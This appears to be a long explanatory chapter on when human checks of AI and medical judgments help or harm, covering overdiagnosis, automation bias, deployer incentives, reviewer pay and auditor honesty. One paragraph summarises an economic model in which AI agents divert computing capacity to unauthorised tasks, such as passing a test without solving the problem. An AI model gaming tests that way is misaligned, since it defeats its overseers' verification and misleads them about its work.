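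The 13.3% estimate is based on 247 cases, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The official range, 8.9% to 19.3%, is a little wider, probably because the sample included set numbers of cases from insurers of different sizes.

The method may also have missed some errors. If the reviewing doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the refusal counted as wrong. Cases where the doctor thought it was unnecessary went to the panel only if the doctor wanted to consult colleagues. On the other hand, the office could not say whether some of the refusals it counted as wrong broke the government's rules, because the guidance was too vague about when insurers may apply their own stricter criteria.

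The sample also included a $108 bill for physical therapy that one insurer had refused because its software confused two of the provider's tax numbers. The insurer discovered the mistake only when the HHS Office of Inspector General asked for the file, and then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills.

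## When a check does harm

Buying more checks doesn't always leave people better off, although in most of the examples so far, a check was a good thing that some people couldn't afford. The clearest example of harm is South Korea, where clinics sold a cheap extra scan, much as RadNet sells its extra mammogram reading. Surgeons then operated on thousands of people whose tumours would probably never have troubled them.

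### A $30 ultrasound

Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid. But many clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an add-on, for which patients themselves paid $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reports that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold in about two decades, while the death rate stayed flat.

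Nearly all of the tumours were of a type that usually never causes symptoms, but almost every patient was treated. About two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed and need replacement hormones for life. According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, insurance claims for more than 15,000 surgical patients showed that 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. The American physician Gilbert Welch, one of the study's three authors, pointed out that clinics also earned money from the biopsies that followed the scans.

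The scans correctly detected cancer. The problem was overdiagnosis, which means detecting a real condition that would never have harmed the patient. Welch argues that as diagnoses multiplied, deaths should have fallen if early detection had been saving lives, or risen if the disease itself had become more common.

Both parts of that argument need some qualification. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, which summarises research for patients, notes that cancers found without screening also rose by 18.7%, so a small part of the increase may have been real. The death rate wasn't quite flat either. *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that it rose from 0.19 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, then fell to 0.36 by 2020. Screening may have contributed to that fall, but deaths kept falling after 2012, when diagnoses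 dropped sharply, and better treatment could also explain the trend.

Income data help separate these explanations. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) divided Korean adults into fifths by household income.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Had thyroid screening in the past two years (2014 survey) | 12% | 26% |
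| Diagnoses per 100,000 people, 2012 | 85 | 148 |
| People with surgical complications per 100,000, 2012 | 15 | 21 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people a year, 2011–15 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Richer Koreans had more scans, more diagnoses and more surgical injuries. They also died of thyroid cancer slightly less often, which could be a benefit of screening. To test this, Kang and colleagues looked at lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose. Richer people had fewer of both and died of them less often. Lower death rates are therefore normal among the rich, and the small gap in thyroid deaths could exist without the scans.

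From 2011 to 2015, the richest fifth had on average about 48 more diagnoses and 0.3 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people than the poorest fifth. Even if the scans accounted for the whole difference in deaths, they would still have done a lot of harm. There would have been roughly 160 extra diagnoses for each death avoided, and on average about 93% of patients had surgery.

### After the warning

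In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, and the press covered the story. Ahn and Welch (2015), in *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer “Epidemic”*, soon reported a significant fall in operations. Diagnoses peaked at 115 per 100,000 adults in 2012 and fell to 64 by 2015. Diagnoses halved among the richest fifth and fell by 40% among the poorest. The richest, who had bought the most scans, apparently also responded fastest to the news that the scans might hurt them.

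Surgeons became more cautious too. Kim, Choi and colleagues found that by 2018 more than half of thyroid operations left part of the gland in place (*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, 2024). The share of patients who had no operation rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9%.

In the same study, thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients each year among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Much of this increase could be because doctors were finding fewer harmless tumours. If 10 people in 100 with dangerous tumours die, the death rate is 10%, and adding 900 people with harmless tumours lowers it to 1% without saving anyone. When doctors stop finding the harmless tumours, the rate goes back up. The researchers also followed the 2018 patients for two years at most, so deaths soon after diagnosis weigh more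 heavily in that group's rate. Still, Kim and colleagues think doctors may now be overlooking some high-risk patients, and they can't rule this out because their data lack tumour stage.

The Financial News (2026) reports that thyroid cancer remains Korea's most common cancer, with 35,440 new cases in 2023, or 12.3% of the total. Patients' five-year survival relative to the general population's was 100.2%, meaning that people with a diagnosis were at least as likely to be alive five years later as people without one. That may reflect good treatment, but it is also what one would expect if many of the tumours were harmless and the people diagnosed were healthier than average.

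### Richer counties and keener patients

Gilbert Welch and Elliott Fisher found a similar pattern in the United States when they compared counties where the median income was above $75,000 in 2000 with counties where it was below $40,000. They chose breast, prostate and thyroid cancer and melanoma because the number of cases found depends heavily on how hard doctors look. Between 1975 and 2013, diagnoses rose much more in the richer counties, but death rates were nearly identical in the two groups, according to WBUR's *With Cancer Diagnoses, Better-Off Americans May Get Too Much Attention* (2017).

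In The ASCO Post's *Overdiagnosis of Those in Higher Income Brackets*, Welch calls this a difference in "observational intensity", meaning how often people have tests, how small an abnormality the tests can detect and how readily radiologists act on it. He adds that health systems serving well-off, healthy people can raise revenue by testing more.

County data don't show whether the people with the extra diagnoses were the richer residents. People in rich counties may also have actually had more cancer, with better treatment keeping their deaths down. Welch thinks better access to new treatments explains why deaths fell somewhat faster in the richer counties. A study led by Charles Harding compared counties by mammography use instead of income. The ASCO Post reports that where the share of women screened was 10 percentage points higher, doctors diagnosed 16% more breast cancers, with no significant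 difference in deaths.

In *Behavior within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines* (2018), the economist Amanda Kowalski re-examined data on individual women from a 1980s Canadian trial. The trial randomly assigned women in their forties to regular mammograms or to usual care. Some women in the usual-care group got mammograms anyway, and some who were offered mammograms didn't have them. Kowalski could therefore distinguish women who would have had mammograms in either group from women who had them only because the trial offered them.

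| | Would have had mammograms anyway | Had them only because of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overdiagnosed after 20 years, per 10,000 women | At least 206 | 58 |
| Share of cancers that were overdiagnosed | At least 36% | 14% |

The women who would have had mammograms anyway were healthier, smoked less and had higher socioeconomic status. They were also at least 3.5 times as likely to be overdiagnosed. Perhaps they had more sensitive tests and more biopsies, as Welch and Fisher suggest for people in richer counties. Or they may have sought mammograms because they had reason to fear cancer. Kowalski made this second explanation less likely by leaving out women with a family history of breast cancer or other signs that they might know they were at higher risk. Her estimates also need an assumption beyond randomisation, because the trial never prevented the women keenest to have mammograms from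 having them.

American guidelines at the time left women in their forties to decide whether to have mammograms. Kowalski argues that this encouraged screening among the women most likely to be overdiagnosed. The trial shows who sought mammograms but not who would have paid for them. Her result still matters for any check that people choose to buy. If doctors find more cancer among people who seek a test, as they did among RadNet's customers, some of the extra cases may be harmless, so the higher detection rate is weak evidence that the buyers benefited more.

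### Why estimates of overdiagnosis differ

Doctors can almost never say that a particular patient's cancer was harmless. Nearly everyone who is diagnosed gets treatment, and nobody learns what would have happened without it, so researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups.

The more common way to estimate overdiagnosis is to count cancers in a group offered screening and in a similar group that was not. But a mammogram might find a tumour at 60 that would have caused a lump at 62, and for those two years, called the lead time, the screened group has one extra cancer. If the study ends before the matching cancers are diagnosed in the other group, it counts early diagnoses as overdiagnoses.

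Researchers can instead use a model to estimate the lead time and compare it with how long patients would otherwise live. Someone whose tumour would have caused symptoms in ten years, but who would have died of a heart attack in five, was overdiagnosed. Modelling avoids a long wait, but the answer depends on assumptions about tumour growth.

*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* (Vratanar and Pohar Perme, 2026) applies both approaches to Slovenia, where breast screening reached different regions at different times. When the model assumed that every tumour would eventually cause symptoms, the average lead time was 3.8 years and the model fitted the data less well. When it allowed some tumours never to progress, the average for the rest fell to 1.8 years, and 33% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. The simple comparison of groups gave 36%.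 The two methods usually disagree by much more than this.

Other estimates are far lower. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* cites a review of 13 European studies that put overdiagnosis at 6.5%, and a later set of studies that ranged from 2% to 22%. Part of the difference lies in what the percentage is a share of. Suppose that, after a long follow-up, there are 100 cancers in an unscreened group and 120 in an equally large screened group, where screening found 60 of them. The same 20 extra cancers then give three different figures:

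| Overdiagnosed cancers as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers expected without screening | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| All cancers in the screened group | 20 ÷ 120 | 17% |
| Cancers that screening found | 20 ÷ 60 | 33% |

Studies also differ in how long they follow women and in whether they count cancers that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, as *Overdiagnosis Due to Screening Mammography for Breast Cancer* notes.

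The Canadian trial that Kowalski used is in dispute. Martin Yaffe, a Toronto imaging scientist, says staff steered women who already had lumps into the mammography group so that they would get a scan. If so, that group had more cancer from the start, and some of what looks like overdiagnosis was ordinary disease. Yaffe and Mainprize (2022), in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, argue that the true rate of overdiagnosis is probably much lower than the rate Canada's official task force has used.

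The University of Toronto asked three outside experts to examine the new claims. Their report, Kalager (2024), *Expert review Panel*, concludes that the claims do not credibly undermine the trial. Of the 15 people the panel interviewed, only one described seeing staff change women's groups, and she had worked about ten shifts at a single centre in 1985. Yaffe, in *University of Toronto should take action on flawed breast screening study*, objects that two of the three experts had already publicly defended the trial's results. Kowalski's percentages are therefore less secure than they look. But the Korean evidence doesn't depend on this trial, and diagnoses there rose far too much for steering of this kind or the choice of denominator to explain.

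### When a human check makes things worse

A human check on an AI judgment can also harm people, because the checker may correct it wrongly. This differs from overdiagnosis, in which a test finds a real condition that would have been better left alone. A more skilled checker makes fewer wrong corrections, whereas a sharper scanner may find even more harmless tumours. The nearest AI equivalent to overdiagnosis would be a reviewer who finds a real but trivial mistake in a benefit claim and stops the payment because of it.

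Let e be the error rate among the judgments that people check, d the chance that a check fixes an error, and w the chance that it spoils a right answer. The average net benefit of a check, measured in errors removed, is

e × d − (1 − e) × w

The first term is the errors fixed, and the term subtracted from it is the right answers made wrong. The two are equal when e = w / (d + w). With the values from earlier examples, d = 0.8 and w = 0.02, that is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, checking does net harm, provided both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

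| Error rate before checking | Errors fixed per 1,000 checks | Right answers spoiled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 18 | +62 |
| 5% | 40 | 19 | +21 |
| 3% | 24 | 19 | +5 |
| 2% | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 1% | 8 | 20 | −12 |

The number of right answers that checkers spoil hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the answers were right before the check. As an AI system improves, its checkers have fewer errors to fix but about as many right answers to spoil. Checks that helped with one version of a system can therefore do harm with the next, even if the checkers are as good as before.

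In the previous section's example, a developer used paid corrections to cut the error rate among better-off people from 5% to 1%. If those people go on buying 1,500 checks, the checks will fix 12 errors and make about 30 right answers wrong. They would do better to stop buying checks, like the Koreans who gave up thyroid scans.

Wrong corrections also make a check worth less to a single buyer. In the first example of a check worth buying, a 5% chance of error and a $1,000 loss made the check worth $40, and the fee and hassle came to $30. If a wrong correction would also cost the buyer $1,000, the check's value falls by 0.95 × 0.02 × $1,000, or $19, to $21. That is less than the $30, so a buyer of average means should decline the check.

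That subtraction applies to a medical answer, where any mistake can hurt the patient, but not to someone contesting a refusal. If a reviewer wrongly approves a loan that the AI was right to refuse, the lender bears most of the cost, although the borrower may later struggle to repay. Similarly, rescoring can't lower a Texas student's score. People contesting decisions like these have little reason to worry about w, so they may ask for checks that reduce overall accuracy.

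Leaving an error in place and spoiling a right answer rarely do exactly the same amount of harm. If leaving an error does ten times as much harm, the break-even error rate falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%. If it does half as much, the rate rises to 4.8%.

The results from Utah's prescription pilot show why this weighting matters. The first reviewing doctor questioned 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and a second doctor found two-thirds of the questioned renewals appropriate. Suppose the second doctor was always right and the first missed no bad renewals. For every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor would have caught three bad ones and questioned six good ones. If both count equally, that is a net loss of three. But questioning a good renewal often meant asking for something like a recent lab result, while a bad renewal could damage someone's kidneys. The first review was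 worth having if a bad renewal did more than twice as much harm as a needless query.

### Too much trust or too little

Both d and w depend on how much checkers trust the AI's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, lowers d because checkers let errors through. Too little trust raises w. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both effects in an experiment that gave cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public advice from an AI system, some of it wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%. But the cadets were still reluctant to follow correct advice, and were no better than the public at accepting it.

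That is a problem for anyone hoping to improve checks by telling reviewers to be sceptical. An invented comparison of three checkers shows why. The last three columns give the net benefit per 1,000 checks at different error rates.

| Checker | d | w | AI wrong 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.40 | 0.005 | −1 | +15 | +76 |
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.02 | −12 | +21 | +144 |
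| Sceptical | 0.95 | 0.05 | −40 | 0 | +150 |

The sceptical checker is the best of the three when the AI is often wrong and by far the worst when the AI is nearly always right. Reviewers therefore need to know roughly how often the AI is wrong on the kind of case they are reviewing.

Even experts find it hard to give an AI's opinion the right weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the predictions did not make them more accurate. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although the two overlap, and so counted some of the same evidence twice.

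Giving the radiologists patient information that the AI lacked did improve their accuracy. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI. A version dated August 2026 reports the same findings. The radiologists were forming a diagnosis, not reviewing a finished AI judgment, but a reviewer also has to weigh their own opinion against the AI's. The finding on patient information suggests that a check is more likely to help when the checker can find out something new, for instance by talking to the patient.

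The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A form that lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written explanation for any change will therefore tend to lower d. It may also lower w, since it discourages careless changes.

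These experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine tested online workers who had no stake in the outcome, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that resembled their own. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check carefully. A doctor whose licence is at risk has more reason to look closely, but may not have time if many cases are waiting.

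The studies are also hard to compare because they use different measures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists, recommends counting an error as automation bias only when a person first reached the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway. The method works only if people record their own view before they see the AI's, which few routine checks require.

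### A second look before a change

Having a second person confirm each change before it takes effect can reduce wrong corrections. At a 5% error rate, the balanced checker changes 59 of every 1,000 judgments, 40 rightly and 19 wrongly. Suppose a second, equally good checker looks only at those 59 and doesn't know what the first one decided. The second checker would agree with about 32 of the right changes and hardly any of the wrong ones. The net benefit would rise from 21 to almost 32, with about 6% more checks.

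In practice the gain would be smaller, because a case that misleads one person often misleads another. If the second checker agreed with half of the wrong changes, the net benefit would be about 22, hardly more than with a single checker. A second look also doesn't correct errors that the first checker missed.

A wrong correction is hard to discover without a second check. A patient who doubts an AI's answer may see a doctor about it, but once the doctor has overruled the AI, the patient has little reason to pay for another opinion.

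## When the company using the AI pays

A company with thousands of similar cases may have more reason than a single patient to look for wrong corrections, and it can learn its AI's error rate from a few hundred checks. If the company pays, whether a judgment gets checked depends on what the company stands to lose, not on whether the subject becomes suspicious and can find $39. The people who do the checking also work for the company whose AI they are judging.

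### How many checks a deployer buys

A deployer that cares only about profit buys checks until the next one would cost more than the loss it expects to avoid. As before, q is the real chance of error and d the chance that a check fixes it. Let L now be the total loss from an error left in place, s the share of that loss that falls on the deployer, and c the cost of a check. The deployer checks a judgment if

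q × d × s × L > c

The check is worth having for society as a whole if q × d × L > c. This is the same as the deployer's own condition only when the deployer bears the whole loss.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 judgments, 500 of them wrong, and all the judgments are sorted into four groups by the AI's confidence. A human check costs $20, corrects a wrong judgment 80% of the time, and never makes a right one wrong. An uncorrected error costs $1,000. The last three columns show what one check is worth to the deployer.

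| AI's confidence | Judgments | Wrong | Deployer bears 100% of the loss | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 500 | 200 | $320 | $80 | $32 |
| Low | 1,000 | 120 | $96 | $24 | $10 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 100 | $32 | $8 | $3 |
| High | 6,000 | 80 | $11 | $3 | $1 |

A deployer that bears the whole loss checks the first three groups, 4,000 judgments, and fixes 336 errors. One that bears a quarter of the loss buys 1,500 checks and fixes 256 errors. One that bears a tenth buys 500 and fixes 160, and one that bears less than about 6% buys none. Errors fixed fall more slowly than checks bought because the deployer drops the least useful checks first, whereas patients facing a charge mostly didn't drop the least useful care first.

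The share s also depends on the kind of error. A lender may lose the money it lends if it wrongly grants a loan, but loses only the profit it would have made if it wrongly refuses one. It therefore has more reason to check approvals, which no applicant will ask it to do. Deployers and subjects tend to look for different errors, so neither can simply replace the other. When a health insurer wrongly refuses a claim, s may even be negative, because the refusal saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals or leaves. The insurer then wouldn't want a check even if it were free, which is a good argument for laws like Colorado's that require one.

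Deployers may favour some subjects too. A mistake costs the company more when the customer can leave or hire a lawyer, so the company has a reason to check that customer's case more carefully. Better-off people could then get more checks without anyone charging a fee. This follows from the formula and is not an observed result.

### Why three models disagree

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to leave much of their AI's work unchecked. In their model, a firm uses AI for any task where it costs less than a human wage, and has a person verify the result only if that costs less than a set budget. The cost of verifying is the wage, multiplied by the time an error takes to show, divided by the checker's experience. With a wage of 100 and experience of 10, verifying a result costs 20 if an error takes 2 units of time to show, and 300 if it takes 30. If the budget is 50, the firm uses AI for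 both tasks and verifies only the first. It expects its own share of the loss from any failure to be less than the cost of the check, and other people bear the rest.

This result depends on holding the budget and the wage fixed while computing power grows. As AI gets cheaper, firms use it for more tasks, but they can't afford to verify more tasks than before. They may even be able to verify fewer, because Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI takes over the junior work that gives people the experience to become checkers.

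Huang and colleagues study firms in which a worker may check less than the employer would like. They assume that the employer's stake in a correct result is larger than the worker's stake multiplied by the share of the worker's effort that the employer counts as a cost. That share is only 30% in their illustration. The gap could close or reverse for a doctor who would lose a licence over an error that does the hospital little harm.

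They also fit the model to data on one clinician reading 38 cases. The reported percentages work out to 17 cases in which the clinician got every diagnosis right alone, 15 with the AI's help, and 14 for the AI alone. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but it illustrates the conflict between the worker, who saves time, and the employer, who gets slightly worse results. Huang and colleagues find that if the employer can observe checking, paying for it directly makes more workers do it.

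Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, concludes instead that owners can buy slightly too much verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less rewarding, and each decides how much to buy at the going wage. But when every firm verifies more, useful production grows and firms compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. If diversion carries no risk to anyone else, people would be better off if all owners together bought slightly less verification.

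Pinter then adds a risk that diversion causes a loss across the whole economy, so one firm's verification also protects other firms. Whether owners buy too much or too little verification depends on which effect is larger. In this version, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does raise welfare.

The model assumes a fixed supply of labour and identical firms. More importantly for human checks, it includes no outsiders such as patients or loan applicants. Apart from the economy-wide risk, the cost of diverted capacity falls on the owner, so s is close to 1. Pinter's result is therefore a good reason not to assume that companies always check too little, but it doesn't show that they check enough for errors that mainly hurt outsiders. For those errors, the budget in Catalini and colleagues' model seems closer to how a deployer would decide.

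### Liability and insurance

Liability raises s by making the deployer pay for harm to others. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this enlarges the verification budget, which may expand the set of tasks that firms check and never shrinks it. How far the set expands depends on how many injured people make a successful claim.

If one wronged subject in ten claims and recovers the full $1,000, the deployer in the table bears 10% of the loss and checks only the 500 judgments with very low confidence. It would check the medium group too only if each successful claimant received more than $6,250 for a $1,000 loss. People can claim only for errors they know about, so liability, like fees, is weakest on errors that look like right answers. A cap on damages like the one in Doctronic's terms of service weakens it further.

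Insurance can undo the effect, because a deployer that pays a flat premium and never pays a claim has no financial reason to limit its errors. The insurer can require checks or charge less to companies that make them, but it will require only the checks that save it more in claims than they cost. In the example, those are the same 500 that an uninsured deployer would buy, so insurance preserves the incentive without adding to it. Insurance can strengthen the incentive when the deployer is too small to pay a large award, since the threat of damages does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt first. Insurers also need to know how often an AI fails, and Catalini and colleagues recommend standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit.

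### The European duty to provide oversight

A legal duty to oversee an AI system applies however much of the loss from its errors the deployer bears. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and deal with anomalies. High-risk uses include grading students and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act doesn't generally require a person to check each judgment, but two people must usually confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

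The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The duty requires a deployer to employ reviewers, but the deployer still decides how much time to give them. Naito describes review as limited by capacity, because the number of cases times the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If 10,000 judgments a week need six minutes each, a company needs 1,000 hours of review, or 25 people working 40 hours. If the volume then grows by 30% and the staff doesn't, each judgment gets about 4.6 minutes, though the company still formally has human oversight. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application after a promotion search less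 and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

Naito's argument is mainly about places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices. A hospital or insurer has more control over its caseload and could hire enough reviewers to keep up. A company with little to lose from errors has less reason to hire them, and a general duty of oversight leaves it some room to let reviews get shorter.

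### Paying reviewers to stay alert

Even a company that wants careful checks may struggle to get them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep a human checker vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable (summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

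A simple case from their model shows why. A company can't see how hard a reviewer looks, so it pays R dollars for each judgment that ends up right. Catching a share d of the AI's errors costs the reviewer effort worth ½d² dollars per judgment. If the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer does best to choose

d = R × e

To get the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, the company must therefore pay 0.8 / e.

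| AI's error rate | Pay per right answer | Value of the reviewer's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 | $0.32 |
| 1% | $80 | $0.32 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $0.32 |

At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99 times in 100 and earns an average of $79.20 per judgment. Careful work raises that by only 64 cents. Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy, can't solve this problem if pay depends only on accuracy. The required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though perhaps much more slowly than in the table.

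In the model, pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine a reviewer $80 for each wrong answer, the reviewer would have the same reason to be careful and would take the job for only about 50 cents a judgment. Few employees would agree to such a fine, but the risk of losing a professional licence may have a similar effect on doctors and lawyers.

Yin and colleagues propose that the company plant known errors and pay reviewers to catch them. If one judgment in 20 contains a planted error and a reviewer earns $16 for catching it, the reviewer again chooses to catch 80% of errors. The bonus averages 64 cents per judgment however good the AI is. The company can also estimate d from the catch rate on planted errors. The method fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases, and it uses some of their time on judgments that affect nobody.

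According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company facing these costs may rationally delay using a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps its staff alert, or drop the human check. Dropping the check can be reasonable, since checking a very accurate AI can do more harm than good.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work typical of financial firms, and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. When the AI gave no confidence values, the person would have to review all of it, because they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the AI to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share to review to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit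 in 17 of 20 tests.

Having the AI also recheck its own work cut the share only to 44%, stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 tests, and took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The study was small, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones, so real savings could be lower.

The supply of good checkers may also shrink. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a skill that fades when people leave cases to an AI and grows when they work on cases where the AI fails. If the skill fades and grows at equal rates, people must work on 83% of cases to keep it when the AI fails 20% of the time, and on 95% when the AI fails 5% of the time. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. If they learn a fifth as much from correct output as from failures, the 95% falls to 81%.

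*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that an organisation with a better automated checker has less reason to invest in human skill. It may then be worse at catching errors when the checker breaks down, even if buying the checker was the right decision overall.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether checkers report honestly comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has used private auditors to measure pollution at industrial plants three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. According to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a plant could also dismiss its auditor after a year.

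*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent teams rechecked a random 20% of their audits. In the second year, the auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

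Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. Under the new system, their reports were statistically indistinguishable from the true levels, according to IGC. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, says false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some false reports evidently remained, so the reports must have matched the true levels on average, not in every reading.

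The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water pollutants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*. If emissions follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile for emissions to about the 42nd. The auditors had no power to clean up a plant, so owners probably cut emissions because they could no longer count on a false report to hide them from the regulator.

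The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, the fixed fee, the rechecks or the bonus mattered most. Gujarat's regulator reformed its system in 2015 and now requires random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Reviewers on the company's payroll

A deployer that employs its own reviewers chooses and pays the people who check its work, as companies did under Gujarat's old audit system. The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah worked under this arrangement. Gujarat shows that it can badly distort reports, but not that it does so when people review AI judgments. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. A salaried doctor doesn't have to win a new contract each year and has a licence to protect, and a deployer needs to know about errors that cost it money.

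A company that uses reviews only to improve its AI benefits from accurate ones. Companies are more tempted to understate errors when a regulator will act on the figure, as in Gujarat, or when customers will see it. A figure produced by a company's own staff may therefore be reliable for internal use but much less reliable in a report to the state.

Gujarat's reforms would be fairly easy to copy. The company using the AI could pay into a fund, and an outside body could assign reviewers at random, pay them a fixed fee and recheck a fifth of their work. If a recheck costs as much as the original $20 check, this adds $4 per judgment, plus the cost of running the scheme. Europe's dispute bodies work in a partly similar way, since the platform pays but the user picks the body. That may give the bodies a reason to please users.

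Rechecking would work less well for many AI judgments than it did for pollution. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions, but honest reviewers may disagree about the same AI judgment, as essay scorers do in Texas. The body running the scheme would need to know how often good reviewers disagree before it could accuse one of leniency.

An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits will examine companies rather than individual judgments, so a loan applicant won't learn from them whether a refusal was right. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, and replace it the following year, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

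## Assigning checks by risk, at random or to everyone

Even when a company or a public programme pays for human checks, it rarely has enough reviewers to look carefully at every case. It can assign them the riskiest cases, assign them a random sample, or have them check every case quickly. The best evidence on checking by risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden.

### A second reader for the riskiest images

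In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could pick out the images that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, AI gave each image in the group it supported a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on images scoring 8 or more, could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. If the AI failed to score an image, two radiologists read it as usual.

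Every image therefore had at least one human reader, and radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests. They often disagreed with the AI, calling back only 39% of the women whose images it had placed in its "extra high risk" group, roughly the top 1%. MASAI is direct evidence about using an AI score to ration human attention, but only an analogy for human checks on decisions an AI has already made.

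The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
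| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, the same reduction as in the interim results. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do.

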